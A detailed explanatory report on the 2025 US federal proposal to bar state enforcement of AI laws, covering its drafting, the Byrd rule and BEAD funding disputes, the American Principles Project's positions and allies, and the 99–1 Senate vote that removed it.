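# The American Principles Project's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

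## What was the moratorium, and what is the American Principles Project?

The moratorium was a provision in the 2025 US federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. House Republicans wrote and passed it that May, and Senate Republicans reworked it in June. A late compromise to cut it to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The American Principles Project (APP), a social-conservative group in Arlington, Virginia, that calls itself "pro-family", was one of its opponents on the right.

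### Preemption through a budget bill

In 2025, states were doing most of the lawmaking on AI in the United States. By the middle of May, legislators in 45 states and Puerto Rico had introduced at least 550 AI bills, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years* (Gross, 2025). Congress had passed no general AI law, but it could still override the states because a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with national ones, but the moratorium contained no replacement rules. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology-policy group, told Gross that the moratorium felt new because of "the complete lack of any regulatory structure".

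Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because it could pass the Senate with fewer votes. An ordinary bill needs 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation is a faster process for bills that change spending and taxes to fit the annual budget plan. It limits debate time, so senators can't block the bill by talking, and a simple majority can pass it.

The Byrd rule, which the Senate adopted in the 1980s to keep unrelated matter out of reconciliation bills, limits that shortcut. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six kinds of "extraneous" matter, two of which bore on the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending or revenue nor the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money. It is also extraneous if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental"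 to its real purpose. The parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, usually reviews the text beforehand, but a senator must still object on the floor. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation is meant to avoid.

The House has no such rule, and its version shows it.

### The House text

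Under Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, no state or local government could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" for ten years from enactment. States could still pass such laws. The section also gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI.

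The moratorium's scope depended on its definitions, and the broadest was that of "automated decision system". It covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". This arguably includes the kind of statistical credit score that lenders used long before anyone called it AI.

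The moratorium might also have blocked state laws that require age checks. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* made this point with some glee on 13 May 2025, since the technology blog regards most state child-safety laws for the internet as unconstitutional. Software that decides whether a user is under age issues a classification, and Republican legislatures had been passing laws that require it. The blog went too far in claiming that every tool used under those laws would count, because estimating age from a face involves statistics but comparing a birth date on a driver's license with today's date does not.

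The exemptions came in two groups. The first protected a state law that met three conditions. Its main purpose had to be clearing the way for AI or streamlining permits and procurement for it. It could not put a substantive requirement on AI unless federal law imposed the requirement or a general law applied it equally to comparable non-AI systems. Any fee had to be reasonable and cost-based. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so on a literal reading a state could enforce a general consumer-protection law against an AI company only if the law promoted AI as well as treating it equally. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the measure, took the view that states would be free to enforce laws on fraud and deception that did not single out AI. A court might have agreed with him, but the wording made his view somewhat harder to support.

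The second exemption let states enforce any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. It did not cover laws that rely on civil fines or private lawsuits. The committee added this exemption shortly before the vote, along with the words about interstate commerce. A spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer-protection groups and were meant to preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

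The House passed the whole bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 to 214. Taxes and spending got nearly all the attention, as IAPP noted, so the vote is poor evidence of what House members thought about AI. Democrat Luz Rivas of California had tried to strike the moratorium but lost in the Rules Committee.

### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

The House version risked failing the Byrd rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate parliamentarian has advised in the past that a "term and condition" must be necessary to how the money is paid out, so that removing it would change the spending estimate. Removing the House ban would not have changed spending, because the Commerce Department would still have spent the same $500 million on the same computers.

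Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore looked for a grant to attach the ban to. He chose Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion program under which the federal government pays states to extend high-speed internet. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints the text that his committee released on 5 June. It worked by amending the BEAD statute in several places:

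1. It added $500 million to the program and made AI infrastructure something states could build with BEAD money.
2. It required each state to certify that it was complying with the moratorium.
3. It barred the government from obligating BEAD money, which means legally committing it, to a state that was not complying.
4. It let the Commerce Department "deobligate", or take back, money from a state that fell out of compliance.
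5. It then set out the ten-year ban itself, in nearly the same words as the House had used, though without the exemption for criminal penalties.

The ban was a flat prohibition inside a grant statute, and the text did not limit it to states that accepted money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank unrelated to the similarly named APP, read it as outright preemption of state AI laws for a decade, despite what Cruz's summary said about conditions.

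Cruz revised the provision. Axios (2025) reported on 23 June that the parliamentarian had approved a version that called the ban a "temporary pause". Two days later, the committee published new text that linked the pause more closely to the funding. On 27 June, the parliamentarian affirmed that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule.

In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI were not convinced that the drafting was sound. They found that even the version current on 30 June said states may not enforce AI laws, and did not say that losing the grant was the only penalty. Courts have let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, so an AI company sued by a state could have raised the moratorium as a defense years after the state took the money. It is hard to describe giving outsiders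 such a right as a necessary condition of a grant, and Arnold and Bullock thought the parliamentarian had not yet ruled on this issue.

### $500 million or $42.45 billion

The other dispute was over how much money a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said it would lose only its share of the new $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) quotes his committee as insisting that the pause was "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". His office added that the government had already obligated all the older BEAD money and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the narrow reading. A later release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, called the scheme an "optional $500 million state AI program".

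Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the whole program was at stake. Her clause-by-clause analysis, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, is based on the fact that BEAD money is obligated in two steps. The federal government had obligated it to the states, but the states had not yet obligated it to the companies that would lay the cable. The new bar applied to money under "this section", meaning the entire BEAD statute, and she read it as covering the second step too. Every state would have to certify compliance, even one that wanted none of the new funds. If a state refused, the department could take back its grant and reissue it with the AI condition attached.

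Her example was Utah, which had an AI disclosure law and a BEAD allocation of $317 million. Her comparison understated the difference, because Utah would have received less than $4 million of the new money if the department had divided it in the same proportions as the old. On Cruz's reading, a state could give up the new money and keep its laws, but few states could have afforded to keep theirs on Cantwell's.

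Cantwell opposed the measure and had every reason to read it broadly, but Arnold and Bullock agreed with her on this point. They thought a court would most likely find that the text affected all $42.45 billion, and that an amendment could fix this. Even by Cruz's own account, taking part carried more risk than the word "voluntary" suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) explained on 30 June that a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause could lose its existing grant too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run the program, was also promoting the bill as one that "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional $500 million program could hardly do.

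### The American Principles Project

Robert P. George, a Princeton professor of jurisprudence, and Frank Cannon, a Republican campaign strategist, founded APP in 2009. Its first notable campaign was against the Common Core, a set of shared school standards. According to American Principles Project's *History*, the group was among the first to oppose the standards and organized against them state by state, helping to win repeal in Indiana. The campaign led APP to complain more broadly that progressives were "putting the federal government in charge of state policy". The 2025 proposal to override state AI laws came from Republicans.

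After the 2016 election, the group turned to the family and to electoral politics. Its stated aim is for families to have more influence in Washington than any other interest, and American Principles Project's *Our Mission* openly describes the method as punishing opponents at the ballot box. The group argues that gun owners and the anti-abortion movement had organizations to fight elections, while families had none. Terry Schilling, a former congressional aide who became president in 2020, promoted the idea in 2021 as "Big Family", a counterpart to Big Tech and Big Pharma. In an essay for *The American Conservative*, Schilling promised involvement "from school boards to the Oval Office". The group now credits its campaigns on women's sports and transgender issues with Donald Trump's victory in the 2024 battleground states, but it offers no evidence for this.

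APP is a 501(c)(4), the tax category for "social welfare" organizations, which may lobby freely and do some campaigning. A related charitable foundation handles research and education, and a political action committee (PAC) handles elections. ProPublica's *American Principles Project*, a collection of the group's tax filings, shows revenue of $5.3 million in 2023, 98 percent of it from contributions. The filings list the investor Sean Fieler as chairman, but 501(c)(4) groups need not disclose their donors. Revenue fell to $3.9 million in 2024, when APP had 14 employees, according to Siviq's *American Principles Project*. That year APP reported about $509,000 in political spending, about ten times the $51,500 it paid outside lobbyists. The PAC received $9.2 million over the two-year 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *American Principles Project Pac*.

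### Its technology campaigns before May 2025

APP took up technology policy through its concerns about speech and children. Jon Schweppe, its policy director, co-wrote *Protecting Free Speech and Defending Kids*, a 2020 report proposing changes to Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to InfluenceWatch's *American Principles Project*, in 2021 the group warned Republicans in Congress that technology companies were buying influence through donations to conservative think tanks, and it joined the liberal group Public Citizen in backing a bill to restrict acquisitions by the largest platforms.

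APP's central demand became age verification, a legal requirement that pornography sites, and later app stores, check whether a user is a minor. The group supports the SCREEN Act for pornography sites and the App Store Accountability Act for app stores, but Congress was still considering both bills in the spring of 2026, according to American Principles Project's *APP Praises Senate Judiciary Committee for Advancing the GUARD Act* (2026). The only progress had come from the states. Louisiana passed the first age-verification law for pornography sites in 2022, and Utah passed the first for app stores in March 2025. Schweppe's job at APP included working with state lawmakers, according to his American Principles Project biography. How much the group did for any particular statute is less clear, since on its history pages it claims a part in Indiana's repeal of the Common Core but not in any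 state's age-verification law.

AI was barely part of APP's agenda. The program description in its 2024 tax filing covers women's sports, sex-change procedures for minors, "Big Tech censorship", critical race theory and gender ideology. The group cared about a ban on state AI laws mainly because it might affect laws that people hadn't thought of as AI laws.

### Who spoke for APP in mid-2025

Schilling was president throughout the fight, so his statements in those months were APP's statements. The same cannot be assumed of Schweppe's. He is the group's best-known voice on technology and has since written about the moratorium at some length, but that does not mean he led the campaign.

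Schweppe could not have been lobbying for APP between the House and Senate votes, because he was a federal official on unpaid leave from the group. He announced on 9 March 2025 that he was joining the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and antitrust agency, as an adviser to its chairman, according to MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson hires two new advisors* (2025). His financial disclosure, in ProPublica's *Jonathan Schweppe*, shows that he stopped being APP's policy director that month and took leave for as long as he worked for the government. He returned to APP in February 2026, according to Weingarten's *'Project 2025' contributor steps away from FTC* (2026) and *Fund the FTC*, in Schweppe's own newsletter, Populist Solutions. He wrote his account of the episode in 2026, as a senior adviser to APP, but he had been working elsewhere when it happened.

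Paul Dupont later held Schweppe's old post. The 2024 filing lists him as communications director, and he signed a letter as policy director in March 2026, but the documents do not show exactly when he changed jobs.

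## What did the group argue, and how strong were its arguments?

### APP's own words

Schweppe was at the FTC in the summer of 2025, so Schilling was left to speak for APP. It is hard to establish what Schilling or anyone else at the group said about the moratorium while Congress was debating it, and APP explained its views on AI most clearly after the vote.

The closest in time is Schilling's Washington Examiner essay, *America First AI puts families first*, written after the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. He praised Trump's approach and worried mostly about who would control the technology. He mainly criticized Microsoft, accusing it of helping the Chinese government censor search results and of funding NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets and that he thought unfair to conservative ones. He proposed only federal remedies, including an FTC investigation of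 dominant AI companies and tax and purchasing rules that favor American ones. He counted "children's futures" among the stakes but did not mention state laws or the attempt to block them, which is surprising for an opponent of the moratorium.

Schilling made the child-safety argument more directly on 30 April 2026, in an American Principles Project press release endorsing the GUARD Act. He said that AI tools were spreading fast and that children needed protection from the sexual material and manipulative chats they might encounter. The bill, then in Congress, would require AI chatbots to verify users' ages and would keep minors away from "AI companions", which simulate emotional relationships.

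This kind of argument supports state authority only until Congress acts. That fits with what Schweppe wrote in March 2026, when he called the case for the moratorium "fairly sound" apart from its neglect of voters who wanted children protected. He did not describe anything APP had done in 2025.

Other groups made the conservative case against the moratorium at the time. Two analysts at the Heritage Foundation, the largest conservative think tank to oppose it, published op-eds against it in June, as did the Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and family life. The institute's *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025) made a partly electoral argument that voters angry about smartphones, social media and app stores had helped Trump return to office, and that the party was now slipping back into "its old libertarian habits". None of these writers spoke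 for APP, but the laws they defended included the age-verification laws that APP had been promoting.

### Would the moratorium have blocked child-safety laws?

Heritage's argument depended on the definition of "automated decision system". Daniel Cochrane (2025) argued in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* that the definition could cover the software that chooses what people see on TikTok and Instagram. At least 12 states required parental consent or age verification before minors could use such platforms, and he thought the moratorium could easily be read as covering those laws.

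His colleague Annie Chestnut Tutor (2025) gave a longer list in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids*, including age-verification laws for adult websites in 24 states and for app stores in Utah and Texas. Some of her examples were a poor fit. She put an Arizona law on medical insurance claims among the country's most innovative child-safety laws, though it only requires a medical director to review denials.

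The argument is much stronger for some laws than for others, and its most alarming example, child sexual abuse material, is one of the weakest. Tutor counted 38 states that had extended their laws on such material to images made with AI. She warned that the moratorium could stop those states from enforcing the laws and the other 12 from enacting them. But a law that punishes someone for possessing or sharing an image regulates that person's conduct, and a court would have to read the moratorium very broadly to treat it as a law "regulating" an AI system. Even on that reading, the House text would have allowed prosecutions because it exempted criminal penalties. The Senate text of 5 June had no such exemption, so a defendant could have tried arguing that the moratorium blocked the prosecution. Tutor was also wrong that the moratorium could stop states from enacting laws, since both texts barred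 only enforcement.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), passed that year, is a much better example. It bars companies from developing or distributing AI systems that produce child pornography and certain other sexual deepfakes, according to Adams (2025), in *As Washington Looks for Way to Pass AI Regulation Moratorium*. Because the act restricts AI systems themselves, the moratorium would have covered it on any reading. The exemption for laws that remove obstacles to AI would not have applied to a prohibition, and the House's criminal exemption would not have protected any part of the act that Texas enforces with civil fines. Texas could still have prosecuted people who made or shared the images, but it would have been unable to act against the company that built the tool.

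TRAIGA also suggests that a state AI law need not be hostile to the industry. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, worked on the bill with its author. He told Adams that they had consulted more than 250 industry leaders over more than a year. The moratorium's wording did not distinguish a law made this way from the California and Colorado measures that the moratorium's supporters complained about.

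App-store laws, the ones closest to APP's own agenda, fall somewhere in between. Utah and Texas require app stores to check ages and obtain a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. The requirement applies whatever method the store uses, so a state could argue that it was regulating stores, not AI. That argument would have been convincing if a store checked identity documents, but less so if it used software to estimate ages.

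No exemption clearly protected app-store laws. Such a law treats AI and other methods alike, but read literally, the exemption also required that the law's main purpose be to promote AI. The likely result was years of litigation, and some states might have chosen not to enforce their laws while federal money was at risk. That would be a serious setback for a state that had just passed such a law, but less serious than the certain loss that some opponents described.

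Senators tried to meet the objection with a late compromise that exempted child-safety laws and some others if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC, a privacy group, pointed out that laws against harms from AI often have to burden AI disproportionately, and gave the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. TRAIGA has the same problem, because its prohibition applies only to AI systems.

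### Whether older laws would have been enough

Supporters of the moratorium replied that laws that do not mention AI would still protect children and consumers. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed laws on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products, along with judge-made common law, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had said in 2024 that the state's existing consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws applied to AI as they would to anything else. Cruz made the same argument in September 2025 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI’s Future be American?*, calling AI-specific state rules "needlessly duplicative and punitive" because criminal, tort and child-safety laws already governed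 the technology.

This reply works well for harms that courts can address afterwards. PolitiFact gave the example of a 14-year-old Florida boy who killed himself in February 2024 after long exchanges with a chatbot. His case does not obviously need a new AI statute, because product-liability law lets a family sue a company over a dangerous product. Some conservatives preferred lawsuits to regulation. The Federalist's *Congress Should Extend The ‘Take It Down’ Act With These 3 Rules*, published on 19 May 2025, argued that the threat of litigation makes companies careful without the government prescribing each precaution. But it also warned that courts might extend Section 230 to chatbots or treat their output as protected speech. Either would leave families with much less legal recourse than Thierer's list suggests.

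The reply is weak on age verification. No general law on fraud or defective products requires an app store to ask a parent before a 12-year-old downloads an app. The states created that duty by statute because older law didn't include it. If a court had held that the moratorium covered such a statute, nothing on Thierer's list would have replaced it.

Thierer's account also supports Heritage's reading more than he may have intended. He wrote that the moratorium would "rightly limit" new state rules on automated decision-making, which he regarded as an indirect way of regulating AI. He added that states could still pass technology-neutral rules as long as these did not interfere with "interstate algorithmic commerce". It is hard to regulate a national app store or social network without interfering with such commerce. Cochrane and Thierer agreed that the definition was broad but disagreed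 about whether it should be.

### States had acted and Congress had not

The states' rights argument was simpler. States had passed laws on AI, Congress had passed hardly any, and the moratorium would suspend the state laws without replacing them with federal ones. Cochrane called the states "laboratories of democracy" and cited experiments that had little to do with children. Utah required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI, and Arkansas and Montana were working out who owns AI models and their output.

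Republican state lawmakers made the same case on 26 June, at a press conference with members from six states. According to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*, Doug Fiefia, a Utah representative who had worked at Google for five years, called a decade "a lifetime in technology". Swift and Whitford (2025) reported that the lawmakers also said the measure violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. This argument was weaker, because Congress may regulate commerce between states and, within limits, attach conditions to its grants. The better objection was that Congress shouldn't use those powers to leave a field without rules.

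The claim that Congress had done nothing was only slightly unfair. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which Cruz had sponsored. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* found in July that only one of the AI bills introduced that year had got through committee, and that none amounted to a general framework.

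Supporters said the federal rules would come later. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee that wrote the moratorium, promised "federal guardrails" and denied that he wanted to replace 50 states' laws "with nothing", according to CBN's *'AI Is a Different Beast. It's Not Human'*. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, said the pause would give Congress "the space to establish a rational, unified national framework", in a statement reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. But the moratorium set no deadline for that framework and would have run for ten years even if Congress did nothing.

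Obernolte had another reason for going first. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that he blamed state legislatures for blocking a federal privacy law the year before. He said they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and would defend their AI laws in the same way. If he was right, every year of state lawmaking makes a national law harder to pass. But state laws also give companies a reason to ask Congress for a national one. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the Republican chair of the Senate's AI caucus, told The Dispatch that the number of states wanting their own rules had brought the issue to a head. A ten-year pause would have relieved much of that pressure.

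### Fifty sets of rules

The main argument for the moratorium was that AI products cross state lines, so companies would have to follow every state's rules at once. Grover Norquist, the president of Americans for Tax Reform, which is best known for opposing tax increases, said that regulation "must come from the federal government" for this reason. The group's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce’s A.I. Moratorium* compared the measure to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which stopped states from taxing internet access. That act shows that Congress can limit state power over a new industry, but it banned only some kinds of tax and left other state laws in force.

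Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, told The Dispatch that the Chinese were not regulating AI "on a province level", and that a patchwork of state laws was like putting water in America's gas tank. Other supporters were concerned about small firms, which can't afford a compliance department. ACT | The App Association's *Update to AI Pause Provision Strengthens Focus on Supporting Innovation* (2025) said that the measure would give small companies the confidence to make "big, multi-year bets on new tech".

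This argument has some merit. A start-up selling hiring software in 20 states could face 20 definitions of a high-risk decision, and reading them all would cost a small firm as much as a large one. But the supporters' figures overstated the problem as it stood in 2025. Thierer cited more than 1,000 pending measures and Americans for Tax Reform cited thousands of proposals, while The Dispatch reported that dozens of bills had passed that year. Many of those laws also had nothing to do with start-ups, and a rule against cloning a singer's voice does not become hard to follow when a second state adopts it.

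The patchwork argument was really about a few large states, above all California. A company that cannot sell one product in California and another elsewhere may follow California's rules everywhere, which would let the state set national policy. Conservatives on both sides disliked that. Cochrane conceded that California and Colorado were imposing "European-style" rules that hurt smaller developers, and he suggested that Congress block such laws and leave other state AI laws alone. This was probably the most sensible proposal in the debate, although he didn't explain how Congress would distinguish them in a statute.

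Tutor used the California argument against the Senate version. She wrote that California, with a budget of $325 billion, could give up its broadband money and go on regulating AI, but a small Republican state with a budget of $4 billion could not. If so, the measure would have restrained the states that conservatives trusted but not California, which they feared. Her point depends on Cantwell's reading of the funding clause. Under Cruz's reading, small states could have kept their laws about as easily as California.

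### The Institute for Family Studies poll

Opponents on the right also had a poll to show Republican senators. In June 2025 the Institute for Family Studies announced that Americans opposed the moratorium by 3 to 1. The Consumer Federation of America reported that 55 percent were opposed and that "strongly oppose" was the most common answer. Together, these figures imply that about 18 percent were in favor and more than a quarter had no opinion. Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 percentage points, according to the institute's summary as quoted by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies.

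The result among Trump voters was the most useful politically because it suggested that Republican senators could vote against the measure without angering their supporters. But the Tech Oversight Project relayed the figures without the sample size or the wording of the question. The wording matters a great deal because people will answer a question about stopping states from protecting children differently from one about replacing 50 conflicting rulebooks. The institute was also campaigning against the moratorium when it published the poll.

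Many respondents had probably never thought about the matter. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said in June that she hadn't known the provision was in the bill when she voted for it, and ordinary voters are unlikely to have followed the text more closely than a member of the House. Answers to an unfamiliar question show which way people lean when someone describes a policy to them, but not how firmly they hold the view or whether it would affect their vote.

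The Institute for Family Studies reported the same 3-to-1 margin late in 2025, from a poll about "AI preemption" with the survey company YouGov. It cited the figure in *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, a letter urging Trump not to block state AI safety measures by executive order. Neither result, as reported, shows how many opponents would have accepted preemption with national rules to protect children.

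## Who were its allies, and how much did it contribute to the 99–1 vote?

Even if all 47 Senate Democrats (counting two allied independents) voted to remove the moratorium, its opponents needed four Republicans to join them. With only three, the vote would tie, and the moratorium would stay in the bill unless Vice President JD Vance voted to remove it. Vance had said on a podcast that he "can go both ways", according to Axios (2025). Conservative opponents therefore had to win over four Republican senators and keep their support.

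### The opposition on the right

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was the firmest of the group's allies. The Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* reported that by early June he was working with Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to strip the provision. The Texas Tribune (2025) listed him among the moratorium's most ardent Republican opponents, with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. On 25 June, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul wrote to Majority Leader John Thune asking him to drop the provision, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Paul told the Tribune the next day that he would support an amendment to remove it.

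Blackburn's opposition was more conditional than Hawley's and left room for a deal. She wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations, but she also told Axios she was willing to work with Cruz so that states could keep protecting people until a national standard was in place.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene announced on 3 June that she would vote against the whole bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium in it. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so losing hers could have defeated it. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservative Republicans, sent Senate Republicans a memo that same month asking them to remove the moratorium.

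Republican state officials had their own laws to defend. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) reported that 17 governors wrote to Thune and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, on 27 June. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, formerly Trump's press secretary, led the letter. The governor of Blackburn's state signed it, but the governors of Texas and Florida did not. Texas had a lot to lose, and Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the provision "federal overreach". U.S. Senator John Cornyn of Texas was also worried about the state's new AI law, though he was reluctant to regulate AI federally.

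Conservative policy groups argued against the moratorium. The Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies did so in op-eds, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography and sex trafficking, called it "unfathomably reckless".

APP's loudest allies were Steve Bannon and Mike Davis. Bannon, a former Trump aide, hosts the podcast *War Room* and urges its listeners to call Congress. Davis is a lawyer who runs the Article III Project, a right-wing advocacy group. They called the moratorium "AI amnesty", meaning that it would excuse technology companies from answering to state law. On *War Room* on 23 June, Davis said it would let the companies censor conservatives, and he pointed to laws in Florida and Texas that right-wing groups had supported to prevent that. APP had been making similar complaints about "Big Tech censorship" for years.

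### What APP did with these groups

The clearest joint action from those weeks concerned Apple. APP, the Article III Project, the Bull Moose Project and the Conservative Partnership Institute were among the conservative groups that asked Attorney General Pam Bondi to investigate the company for lying in court. In a lawsuit against Apple by Epic Games, a video-game company, the judge had described one Apple executive's testimony as full of misdirection and lies.

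The Apple letter is evidence that APP and Davis's group were willing to campaign together against a large technology company in the month the Senate was working on the moratorium, but the letter was about perjury. The Tech Oversight Project, which opposed the moratorium and was eager to show how much of the right agreed, covered the letter and the conservative opposition in the same newsletter. It listed APP only in the item about Apple, not among the conservative opponents of the moratorium.

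Two large coalitions of child-safety groups also wrote to congressional leaders, on 27 and 30 June, but APP is not listed as a signatory of either letter. Its absence is a little surprising, because the Institute for Family Studies, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Center for Arizona Policy, a state-level social-conservative group, signed both. Many other signatories were liberal, including a teachers' union and the NAACP, but APP had worked with liberals on technology before, including in 2021 with Public Citizen, which signed the first letter.

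Not signing proves little by itself, since Heritage and the Article III Project are missing from both lists and nobody doubts that they opposed the moratorium. But there is public evidence of their opposition elsewhere. On this issue, APP's connection to most of these allies was only that it agreed with them, and even that is easier to show from its general views than from anything it published at the time.

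### The five-year deal

Blackburn and Cruz negotiated over the weekend of 28 and 29 June. Their text cut the moratorium from ten years to five and added exemptions for laws protecting children, artists and workers, and for laws against identity theft, according to Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025). They offered it as amendment 2602. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025) warned on 30 June that it would count a vote for the amendment against senators in its ratings.

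EPIC (2025) recalled that the carve-outs covered the laws Blackburn had worried about, including the ELVIS Act and laws on child sexual abuse material. But the "undue or disproportionate burden" test still applied, and laws aimed specifically at AI would often fail it.

The more than 130 organizations that signed the letter of 30 June added two objections. They expected companies to use the vague wording to challenge almost any state law, including laws already in court. Like Tutor, they also expected states with large budgets to turn the money down, since $500 million comes to only about $10 million a state. The second objection weakens the first, because if California and New York could refuse the money and keep enforcing their AI laws, the deal endangered fewer laws than the letter's more alarming passages suggest. A small state that took the money and then had to defend its child-safety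 laws in court would still have made a bad bargain.

Even so, the deal looked likely to hold on Monday morning, and Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that it had momentum. That day, Transformer's newsletter writer, who wrote *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, said on social media that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight, and had to take it back within 24 hours.

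### From Monday morning to the vote

The fullest account of those hours is Tina Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge. Nguyen reports that Davis called Bannon at about 8 a.m. on 30 June and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had thought the matter was settled. Davis told him that the compromise was worse than the original, and the two spent the day attacking the compromise on air.

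Bannon also spoke to Blackburn that morning. By his account, he told her that his audience would back her with calls and messages and that she didn't have to compromise. By 2 p.m. lobbyists had heard that she might offer an amendment to strip the provision. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his program that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. She confirmed her withdrawal at 8 p.m. and an hour later filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as co-sponsor.

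She said in her statement that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not reject preemption, but she wanted Congress to pass preemptive federal laws first, such as an online privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to protect minors.

Nguyen counted the Senate as split 50–50 once Blackburn had joined Hawley, Paul and the Democrats. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on to the amendment, bringing its support to 51. That count leaves out Johnson, and if he opposed the moratorium as strongly as The Texas Tribune had reported, Blackburn's return was enough to remove it even without Collins.

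Cruz's only remaining hope was that Trump would intervene. The president had reportedly approved the compromise over the weekend, and its supporters hoped he would endorse it publicly and get his loyalists to back it. Davis, who was in touch with the administration, was asking officials to keep Trump out of it. The compromise's supporters expected a statement from Trump at about 1 a.m., but none came.

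The Senate voted on Blackburn's amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a marathon session in which senators took at least 45 votes on the budget package. It was the only amendment that had passed by then, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records the result as 99 to 1. Tillis cast the one vote to keep the moratorium. He had announced on Sunday that he would not run for reelection, so he had less reason than his colleagues to worry about how his vote would look. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy.

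### Why 99 senators voted the same way

Cruz voted to remove his own provision. According to The Hill, as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, he acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Once the amendment had a majority, a Republican who voted against it would have angered governors, parents' groups and Bannon's listeners without saving the moratorium. Most of the 52 Republicans who voted yes had never publicly opposed the moratorium, and some presumably still favored it.

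In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the Senate had come together to declare that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". The Center for American Progress (2025), which also opposed the moratorium, interpreted the vote more cautiously. It attributed the defeat to how Cruz had to write the provision to satisfy the reconciliation rules, and it denied that nearly all senators opposed blocking state AI laws.

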